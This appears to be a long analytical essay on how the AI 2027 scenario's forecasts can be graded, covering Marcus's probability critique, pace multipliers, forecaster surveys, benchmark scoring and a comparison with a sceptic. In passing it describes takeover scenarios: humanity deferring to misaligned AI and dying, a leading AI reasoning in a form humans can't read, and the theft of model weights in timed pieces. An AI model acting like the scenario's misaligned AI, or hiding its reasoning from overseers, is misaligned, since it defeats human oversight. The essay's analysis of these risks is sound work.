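In its clarification, the AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian* and other newspapers exaggerated how far its forecasts had moved by comparing the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Anyone who started from the 2027 in the title would have calculated a delay of about three and a half years. But the group admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and it added a note about them to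 the opening page only in November 2025. Later, about three months after releasing a new forecasting model, the group reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Marcus's arithmetic

The best-known attempt to put a probability on the whole story came from a critic. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that it depends on eight critical developments, gives each a 5% chance, assumes for simplicity that they are independent, and multiplies:

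0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concludes that the chance of the story's ending coming true is indistinguishable from zero, and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's figure is so low largely because it treats the developments as independent. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives the right answer only if one development doesn't change the chance of the next, and in this story each one helps to cause the next. A company that has automated programming is much more likely to automate the rest of AI research, and a government that has just watched China steal a model is more likely to step in. If the first development has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is more than 200 million times Marcus's figure.

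The 5% is also an assumption. Marcus calls it generous, but he doesn't list the eight developments or estimate the probability of each. The result depends almost entirely on those probabilities. If each were 80%, the product would be 17%, and if each were 50%, it would be 0.4%.

Even a correct calculation would have been less informative than Marcus suggests. As Kahn and Wiener noted, even the most probable of many possible futures can have a tiny probability. In 1984, an exact account of the coming Soviet collapse would also have had a tiny probability, even though it would have turned out to be right. Readers need to know whether a story is more or less likely than the alternatives.

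The danger also doesn't depend on all the details. Marcus applies his figure to the race ending's strangest image, in which human-like creatures bred by the AI sit in offices and approve of everything it does. Lifland told Filan that once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems, disaster can happen in many ways, and that biological weapons were just the way the team chose. Someone who accepts this argument could think the published ending almost impossible and still assign a high probability to catastrophe.

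Marcus also argues that any late development would delay everything after it, and he thinks the delay would be years if not decades. This is a fair criticism of the dates. But a late superintelligence is very different from none, and Marcus counts both as the same failure in his multiplication.

He is still partly right that the team gave no probability for their story or for any alternative. He overstates this slightly, because AI 2027 has a second ending, which he mentions in a footnote, and a supplement gives probabilities for when superhuman programmers will arrive. He calls that supplement thoughtful, though he notes that only one of its three forecasts gave such programmers as much as a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. But the text never gives the chance of an ending like the race, an ending like the slowdown, or a future in which AI progress stalls and neither happens. Nobody could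 sensibly estimate the probability of every event in the story happening together, but the team could have estimated the chances of a few broad outcomes. Readers could then have seen how much more likely the team thought their best guess was than their second best.

### Forecast when right, fiction when wrong?

Without such numbers, the team could in principle take credit for whatever comes true and dismiss the rest as storytelling. For example, the story has the stock market rising 30% in 2026. An admirer could call that a successful forecast if the market did rise by about that much, or say that the figure was incidental to a story about AI research if the market fell. Either reply would sound reasonable, because the team didn't say beforehand which details should count as forecasts. The experts Tetlock studied made similar excuses, and a story allows more of them than a list of questions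 would.

The footnotes leave less room for this, though they don't remove it. In a footnote to the vague sentence about AI agents struggling to get widespread usage, AI 2027 forecasts that the agents of mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%. Anyone can look up the actual score, but the test measures what the agents can do, not how many people use them, so the score can't show whether they struggled to get widespread usage. The forecast also has no margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the team would have considered a score of 58% a near miss or a serious mistake.

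Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, put part of this objection to Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). She told him that many readers, and she herself in places, thought AI 2027 felt like science fiction, and asked what he gained from writing a narrative instead of the specific, numerical predictions that superforecasters make. Kokotajlo replied that he encourages everyone to make those predictions too, and called the narrative "a complement" to them "rather than a substitute". He accepted that anyone who tells a whole story will get a lot of it wrong.

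Kokotajlo gave several examples of what a narrative adds. Writers who work through an idea that seemed crazy may find that each step makes sense, or they may find that a plausible-sounding future has plot holes nobody can fix, as the team did with the longer slowdown. Stories can also clear up arguments in which people use the same abstract phrase, such as "fast takeoff", for different things, and they can raise questions nobody had thought to ask. Kokotajlo said he began to wonder how chatbots would come to describe themselves only because he reached that point in an earlier story, published in 2021.

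This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the story wasn't worth writing. It doesn't fully answer the charge about hits and misses, because a narrative can only complement ordinary forecasts where those forecasts exist. AI 2027 has many such forecasts for computing power and test scores, but few for politics, which decides much of the plot. The team also relied on past hits, calling Kokotajlo's 2021 story "surprisingly successful" on the opening page, though they admit in the same sentence that it got many things wrong. When Collier asked about that story's predictions for chip factories, Kokotajlo said they were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge".

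The AI Futures Project took some risks that a novelist would not. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about a forecast so much that it would have written the story very differently. It also promised $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and invited people who disagreed with a forecast to bet against it.

The bets come closest to what Tetlock wants, because people have to agree on a date, on odds and on what counts as winning. Someone who gives AGI a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should be willing to risk $20 to win $80, but not $30 to win $70. The bets that people accept or refuse can therefore reveal a probability that the story leaves out, though nobody could collect on a bet that the race ending will happen, because humanity dies in it. The bounties are a weaker check, since the group decides whether someone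 has changed its mind or written a good enough alternative.

### AI 2040 as a recommendation

AI 2027 describes what the AI Futures Project thought would probably happen if companies and governments kept racing. The group labelled its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, more carefully, as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) described *AI 2040* as a call for an international deal and a slower, verified path to superintelligence.

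The group defends *AI 2040* with some of the same arguments it used for *AI 2027*. It compares its work to war games about Taiwan and says that writing out a full story exposes weaknesses that a summary would hide. In *AI 2040* it applies this test to policies. The group thinks most proposals for governing AI prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which they succeed, and it wanted to put its own plan through the same test before criticising anyone else's.

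The label affects which predictions can be graded. *AI 2040* won't have failed as a forecast if the United States and China never make the deal its plan calls for in 2029, because the group doesn't expect them to make it. The group's predictions about the plan's effects are conditional, so nobody can score them unless governments carry out the plan. In *AI 2027*, only the slowdown ending has such a condition. The rest of the story describes what the team thought most plausible without any change of policy, and it can be checked against events whatever governments decide.

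In *AI 2040*, the group says it "predicted" in AI 2027 that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That claim is much broader than the plot of either ending, and it has no date. *AI 2040* also predicts that AI companies will "probably" build AI smarter than humans within the next 1 to 10 years. This prediction has a deadline of July 2036, but readers still have to guess what probability the group had in mind.

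## How has AI 2027 been scored so far?

By the time AI 2027 came out, readers had graded an earlier scenario by its lead author, Kokotajlo. *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), published more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, described how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each later year as if everything he had described so far had happened. He knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, but he fully expected the real world to diverge from his quickly.

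In the story, chatbots are fun but erratic in 2022, and by 2023 companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. AI assistants finally work in 2026. Meanwhile, AI-driven propaganda and censorship divide the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

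*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a review on LessWrong, picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The reviewer also rated how hard each prediction was, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Kokotajlo's clear misses were all rated 3 or higher. But the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some items, such as "the hype is building", would be hard for anyone to settle. The reviewer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027.

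Two graders reached opposite verdicts on the same prediction. Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that "we don't see anything substantially bigger", meaning bigger AI models. The LessWrong reviewer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss when she went through the story with Kokotajlo in 2026, because developers had trained some bigger models, and he agreed.

The reviews do agree that Kokotajlo was better on technology than on society. He foresaw that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves while working on a problem and would then develop into agents. He expected developers to build the agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. On propaganda, he told Collier, "I think I basically missed this." The internet also didn't split as he had described. Although some of his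 errors exaggerated AI's influence, he understated chatbot use. He described hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, but by his own estimate the real number was already in the billions.

Nardo (2026) offers an explanation in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. People who predicted AI's abilities well did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. They have no such trends to help them predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. Kahn noticed much the same difference in the 1960s.

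### Does the first story make the second more credible?

AI 2027's opening page mentions the success of the 2021 story, and many people took the new scenario seriously partly for that reason. The trouble is that people tend to notice an old forecast only if it has come true. Suppose 50 people had published stories like Kokotajlo's in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing as well as he did by luck. The chance that at least one of them would is

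1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

With only five such writers, the chance falls to 23%. Nobody seems to have counted them, but there were probably few. Kokotajlo called this kind of writing neglected, and he challenged anyone who later held his errors against him to show a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. So luck probably isn't the whole explanation, although he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

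His 19 correct predictions are also weaker evidence than 19 independent successes, because many depended on the same idea, that developers would keep making language models larger and find them increasingly useful. If that was right, expensive training runs, rising revenue and excited investors were all likely to follow.

The 2021 story also stops just before the events that make AI 2027 so alarming. Kokotajlo later said he had drafted a chapter on 2027, in which AI takes over, but found it hard to write and never finished it. Reviewers have therefore graded only the years before a takeover, and their grades provide little evidence about whether he was right to expect one.

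Collier asked him how far the first story's record should raise her trust in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He thought AI 2027's period was easier to predict because it looked fewer years ahead, but harder because it includes more technological changes. That seems fair. His record is a reason to take the technical side of AI 2027's first two years seriously, but it gives much less support to the politics and hardly any to the events of late 2027.

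### The pace multiplier

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the first grading of AI 2027 by its own authors, covering events up to the end of 2025. They measured how fast AI was progressing compared with the story, rather than counting how many predictions had come true. Their measure, the pace multiplier, is real progress as a fraction of the progress AI 2027 depicted. If something doubles in six months in the story but takes nine months in reality, its multiplier is 6/9, or about 67%.

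A footnote sets out their method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or veering off in another direction. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

Their headline figure was 65%. They sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories, scored each category and combined the scores, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI systems can do. That is a sensible reason, and it led them to publish the less flattering number, but someone who thought computing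 power was the best guide to the future could just as sensibly have chosen 84%.

The choice matters because they use the multiplier to work out new dates. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so an event in the story moves to

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / multiplier

In this calculation the authors have AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027, and superintelligence arriving at the end of that year.

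| Multiplier | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

Different ways of averaging the same evidence can therefore move the forecast date of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

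### The predictions behind the 65%

The individual results varied a lot.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
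| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but perhaps no training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 |

AI 2027 was clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the expected 13. Revenue, however, was slightly higher than in the scenario.

The result for coding time horizons depended on which of the team's own curves counted as the prediction. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in skilled human time, for a system to complete it 80% of the time. The AI 2027 team had shared a graph of how this would grow, but it contained an error. Real progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve that the April 2025 model actually produced for AI 2027's pace. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the team's reasoning, but under the forecasting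 standard the 0.66 figure should probably count for more, because it better tests what readers were told to expect.

The story did worst on research uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the story, AI research reaches 1.9 times its unaided speed by the end of 2026. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that they had overestimated uplift from the start, and thought that by the end of 2025 it had only reached about the level they had assumed for the beginning of the story. The group replied in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog that this starting error arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since uplift had improved during the year. But a forecast can be wrong about the current level as well as the rate of change. The story's superintelligence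 depends on AI speeding up AI research, so the group may have been wrong about the quantity that matters most to the plot.

### Verdicts without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the text passage by passage and judged most of it to be on pace. They marked the claim that AI agents would struggle to become widely used as correct, and the claim that coding agents would start to work like employees as fairly accurate. But they found little sign that people were giving these agents instructions through Slack or Teams, as in the story. The race between companies was closer than they had expected. In the story the leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at no more than two months.

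They gave themselves little credit for describing how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, because companies were already doing that in April 2025. They left open whether they had been right that 2025 would bring no incident as extreme as the worst of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". AI 2027 excludes cases in which a user eggs the chatbot on, but in this case both the users and the chatbot's own behaviour had played a part.

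Some readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to these verdicts. One said the team had predicted that models would be updated "frequently" without saying how often, and would have graded that passage B or B−. Another noticed that, on the team's graph, the story's late-2025 model could handle coding tasks lasting between a week and a month. No real model came close to that, so the reader wondered how the passages about the fictional model could be mostly correct. A third thought the team had overstated the significance of OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to raise their warning levels for biological weapons. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter level.

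When scoring AI 2027, the authors had to decide after the event what many of their own sentences meant, and someone else could honestly read those sentences differently and reach a different grade. Nothing suggests that they were trying to flatter themselves. They volunteered several misses, and when a reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best models sooner than the story implied, they agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

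Outsiders have graded the scenario too. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, found that nearly everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". This sounds much better than 65% partly because it is stated as a delay rather than a pace. If the first five months of the scenario took six months, progress was already running at about 83% of the predicted pace, and the delay would keep growing at that rate.

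The *AI 2027 tracker*, an independent project run by someone in Hamburg, followed 53 predictions. By April 2026 it rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine predictions that were not yet testable, and to 87% without the 13 rated only "emerging" as well. The tracker found that many capabilities were late but some dangers had come early. For instance, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before a model in the story could do so.

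### The August 2026 revision

The authors graded their own work again on 16 August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for its calculations.

The estimated pace of AI progress rose from 65% to 75% of the pace in AI 2027. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the measure had also changed. The later estimate excluded older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses. It also left out the computing budget of the story's leading Chinese company, because there was too little data, and used separate uplift estimates for public and internal models. These changes are reasonable for describing the current pace but less suitable for judging the original story, since a failed prediction still counts after its date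 has passed.

AI 2027's largest error was about public attention. The forecasters had chosen an opinion survey to measure it, and the survey showed no progress towards the level in the scenario. They thought AI had still become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but forecasters have far more reason to look for faults in a measure when its result is unfavourable.

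Lifland and colleagues thought the story's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next part, "China Wakes Up", was less so. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues said they would probably have heard if this had happened, and Nardo noted on 1 December that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently. The story was more accurate about how far behind China would be. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and Lifland and colleagues estimated a gap of about seven months. They also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't reached the level of security that the story's company has by then, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

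This is the authors' only grading of their predictions for 2026 so far. In late November, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no later grading, and some claims, such as the 30% rise in the stock market, can't be settled until the year ends.

### What the multiplier leaves out

The pace multiplier measures how quickly events are moving along the path described in AI 2027. If they are moving at three-quarters of the predicted speed, for example, we can estimate when the scenario's later events will happen, but only by assuming that events will stay on that path.

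In their third step, the authors check whether events are veering off in another direction, but they don't specify how much of a difference would count. China's failure to centralise, for example, had no effect on the 75% because centralisation wasn't one of the numerical predictions, even though Chinese politics drives much of the plot. If events were simply following AI 2027 more slowly, we would also expect the different measures to lag by similar amounts. Instead, revenue moved ahead of the story while uplift and public attention fell well behind. Lifland and colleagues admit that a "pace" is not a very natural way to describe the uplift result.

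We also can't learn much from the multiplier about whether progress will accelerate as it does in the story, because a good match on the early part of a steepening curve is weak evidence about the rest of it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that a typical curve at AI 2027's pace reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd (2026) thought, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that a forecast of about 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. If that forecast is right, AI will finish 2026 more than four doublings short of 120 hours, although it had kept up with that kind of curve through 2025. METR's measure becomes less reliable for longer tasks, so the true gap may be smaller.

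A multiplier also can't show whether anyone was well calibrated, because it doesn't use probabilities. A writer who thought there was a 90% chance that events would broadly follow AI 2027 would have received the same scores, 65% in February and 75% in August, as a writer who thought the chance was 10%. These figures do not mean that 65% or 75% of the predictions came true, or that the story has a 75% chance of being right.

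AI 2027's authors gave the result little weight. In August, when Kokotajlo updated his forecast for automated coding, the 75% result moved it by one month. Most of the forecast came from a model that combined time horizons, uplift and revenue. Some AI Futures Project readers were especially doubtful about revenue, since a company can sell more of its AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers.

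### Forecasters who gave numbers in advance

A survey by the AI Digest shows what a grader can learn when people state their uncertainty beforehand. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were far from a random sample of forecasters. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

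| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
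| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may be out of date. Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters, but respondents were clearly overconfident about revenue. A pace multiplier can't provide this kind of finding. The finding isn't conclusive, though, because there were only seven results, and all the forecasts on a question were scored against the same one.

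The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of several dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average one-sided Brier score of those answers is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth, on AI's powers of persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

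The survey and AI 2027 both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and how much the public would worry about AI. AI 2027 was much closer on revenue, perhaps partly because it was finished a few months later, using newer figures.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the technical benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected them later, and the small difference could easily have been chance. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that early results will settle the argument about superintelligence, because someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what those scores will lead to.

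### Todd's comparison

Todd compared many forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly all had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did somewhat better. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue, with its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

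Todd called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. This helps put the 75% in context, because a forecast that was too fast may still have been closer than its rivals. But Todd's assessment isn't independent, since it relied on the authors' own estimate of 70% to 90%. It also covers a period in which progress beat most people's expectations, which favours fast forecasts. AI 2027 was deliberately a fast scenario, built around the authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their median. If progress had stalled in 2025, a much slower scenario would have scored best, even though its author might have been no more skilful.

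Todd's own record shows that a miss is easier to see when the forecast includes a number. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If that counts as a Yes, Todd's Brier score on the question is 0.86.

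## What would each standard have a grader do?

A forecast scorer and a scenario planner who graded the same three passages of AI 2027 would ask quite different questions.

| Passage in AI 2027 | Date in the story | The scorer's question | The planner's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company's new model scores 80% on OSWorld, a test of computer use | Early 2026 | Did a model reach 80% by an agreed date? | What should an employer do once AI can use a computer as well as its staff? |
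| AI agents are impressive but unreliable | Mid-2025 | How often did they fail, and at which tasks? | Which jobs can an agent do without somebody checking? |
| China steals the leading company's best model | February 2027 | Did it happen, and how likely did the authors think it was? | What could the company do about it beforehand? |

### An 80% test score

OSWorld gives an AI system ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a document or managing files, and records the share it completes. The 80% OSWorld score in a footnote is one of the easiest claims in AI 2027 to grade. The scorer defines what would count as correct, establishes how likely the authors thought it was, waits for the result, calculates a Brier score, and compares it with the score of a rival forecast or a simple rule.

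Even here the criteria cause trouble. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8%, according to Vellum, a software vendor that took the figure from Anthropic's own documentation. Anthropic released the model on 16 April, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026). A lenient grader would call the forecast correct, but a strict one could find several reasons to disagree:

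- April may not be "early 2026". If the deadline was 31 March, Opus 4.7 came 16 days late.
- The 82.8% is a revised score. Anthropic had fixed a bug in a tool for zooming in on the screen and let the model write much more at each turn, so a grader working in April would have seen a different number.
- The forecast was about the leading company. If that means OpenAI, which the authors used when they graded revenue, the nearest result in Vellum's list is GPT-5.5's 78.7%.
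- These scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test that came out after AI 2027. Epoch AI notes that its makers later changed another 10% of the task instructions. If the old instructions made some tasks impossible, AI will seem to have improved more than it did.

The test can also mark a success as a failure. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five computer-use tests had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the test had wrongly rejected the agent's work, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. If GPT-5.5's failures included the same share of wrongly rejected work, its true score would be

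78.7% + 0.107 × 21.3% ≈ 81%

which is enough to turn a miss into a hit. This is only an illustration, because the rate may differ on OSWorld-Verified and Qian's audit didn't look for failures that the tests had passed.

Good criteria settle some of this beforehand. On the forecasting site Manifold, the rules for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* exclude systems that make several attempts at a task and automatically pick the best, because the human testers seem to have had only one attempt. In October 2025 an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70%, about human level, by choosing among ten attempts, so it might not have counted. But the rules didn't prevent every dispute. After the corrected test came out, Manifold users discussed how to settle a question about the original, since perhaps nobody would run the old version again.

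The scorer also needs a probability, and the authors didn't give one. The result depends heavily on how the grader fills the gap.

| How the grader reads the forecast | Brier score if a model reaches 80% in time | Brier score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 1 |
| 80% likely | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last reading may be the fairest. If a score of 80% was AI 2027's median, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened, so the Brier score would be useless for judging it.

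It makes more sense to measure how far off the number was and compare that error with another forecaster's. The median forecast for OSWorld at the end of 2025 was 60% in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. AI 2027 has 65% for mid-2025 and 80% for early 2026, so a straight line from the end of June to the end of March gives 75% at the end of December. AI 2027 was much closer than the survey to Epoch AI's current result of 72.6%, but the survey was slightly closer to the original result of 66.3%, missing by 6.3 points to AI 2027's 8.7.

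A planner deciding how many clerks to train over the next five years would hardly care whether AI passed 80% in March or in April. By August, a Chinese agent had reached 90.2% on OSWorld (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). The planner would instead ask whether the forecast had made anyone reconsider how many clerks they needed.

### Agents that are "in practice unreliable"

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this passage as broadly accurate, adding that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they expected. They gave no measure of reliability, so a scorer could not check the verdict.

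People can disagree about whether a technology is reliable even when they assess it in the same week. On 6 September 2026, Furze's *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) concluded from the latest releases that AI could now, for the most part, use a computer. Four days earlier, the Chinese site Sina Technology (新浪科技) had published *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), an article on a test of everyday tasks on real websites. The headline gives the score as 33% and describes all the leading models as doing badly.

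Scores also vary between versions of OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld but 75.7% on a version that checks an agent's progress step by step. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that the top agent in late August completed 73% of the tasks in a newer version, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 63%.

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. OSWorld-Pro divides some 300 tasks into about 2,800 smaller goals, or roughly nine per task. If an agent achieved each goal 95% of the time and needed all nine, it would finish only

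0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of its tasks. Someone who counted steps would call this agent reliable, while someone waiting for a finished job probably wouldn't.

To grade the passage, a scorer would have to turn it into a question, such as whether the best agent at the end of 2025 would fail more than 25% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. By Epoch AI's current figure, it failed 27.4%, so the answer is yes. With a threshold of 30%, the answer would be no. The passage gives no threshold, so the grade would depend partly on the scorer's choice.

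Forecasters can avoid this by giving each description a probability in advance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reviews ten such forecasts. For each of five areas, including mathematics and logistics, the forecaster had named an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to play *Pokémon*, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. A grader still has to decide how well a typical ten-year-old plays, but knows what would count as a success and how confident the forecaster was.

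A planner would treat the passage as advice. In the story, many companies find uses for agents despite their mistakes, and by early 2026 the leading model resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. A shop owner who read this in April 2025 might have let an agent draft refunds but kept a person to approve them. That would have been sensible whether agents got 15% or 40% of refunds wrong, but wasteful if they got only one in a million wrong, so even the planner needs the description to be roughly right.

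### The theft of a model

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) in February 2027. In early December 2026 that date is still two months away, so a scorer has time to write proper criteria.

The main difficulty is secrecy. A company might not notice the theft of its weights, and a government that did notice might keep quiet. A question that resolves Yes only if the company or the US government publicly blames China during 2027 would be easy to settle, but it could resolve No after a successful theft. A scorer who waits for leaks and memoirs instead might wait for decades. The scorer must also decide whether stealing an older model, or stealing from the second-best company, would count.

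It is also unclear how likely the authors thought the theft was. The AI Futures Project includes it in the last part of the story that feels close to a robust prediction, and argues that no AI company is likely to have good enough security to stop China in the near future. A reader might reasonably infer a probability of 70% from this. But Scott Alexander described the story as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered possible. If there is only a 20% chance that an AI as capable as the stolen one exists by February 2027, the chance that China has stolen one by then can't be more than 20%.

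The planner can grade AI 2027 without waiting to see whether its events happen. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail, with the thieves copying the model in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, each from a different server. These numbers are consistent, since the pieces add up to the model's 2.5 terabytes, and at just under a gigabyte a second each would take about two minutes to leave the building, well within the five minutes the scenario allows. For the scorer, details like these make the passage less likely to come true exactly as written, but they are useful to a company's head of security, who can compare them with the company's own servers.

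The planner might also notice that OpenBrain closes many of its fast internet connections after the theft. AI 2027 estimates that this slows research only a little. Thieves would then need more than three months to copy OpenBrain's next model, which is about four times as large. A real company could ask why it should wait for a theft before doing the same. That is a good question even if nobody ever tries to steal its model, although the answer depends on whether AI 2027 is right about how much research would slow.

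### Scoring the story against a sceptic

A scorer who can't get a probability from the authors can still compare their story with a rival prediction. One is *My AI Predictions for 2027* by Lunt, a programmer who thought AI 2027 was "way off" and listed what would and wouldn't have happened by the end of 2027. Several items on the list directly contradict the story.

| AI 2027 | Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 |
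|---|---|
| February 2027: Chinese spies steal a model's weights | This hasn't happened |
| March 2027: the leading AI begins to reason in a form that humans can't read | Language models still reason in text |
| July 2027: developers make polished video games in a month | They can't make games of 2025 quality that fast |
| October 2027: a committee votes on whether to keep using the leading AI | No government oversight committee with the power to pause AI has discussed doing so |

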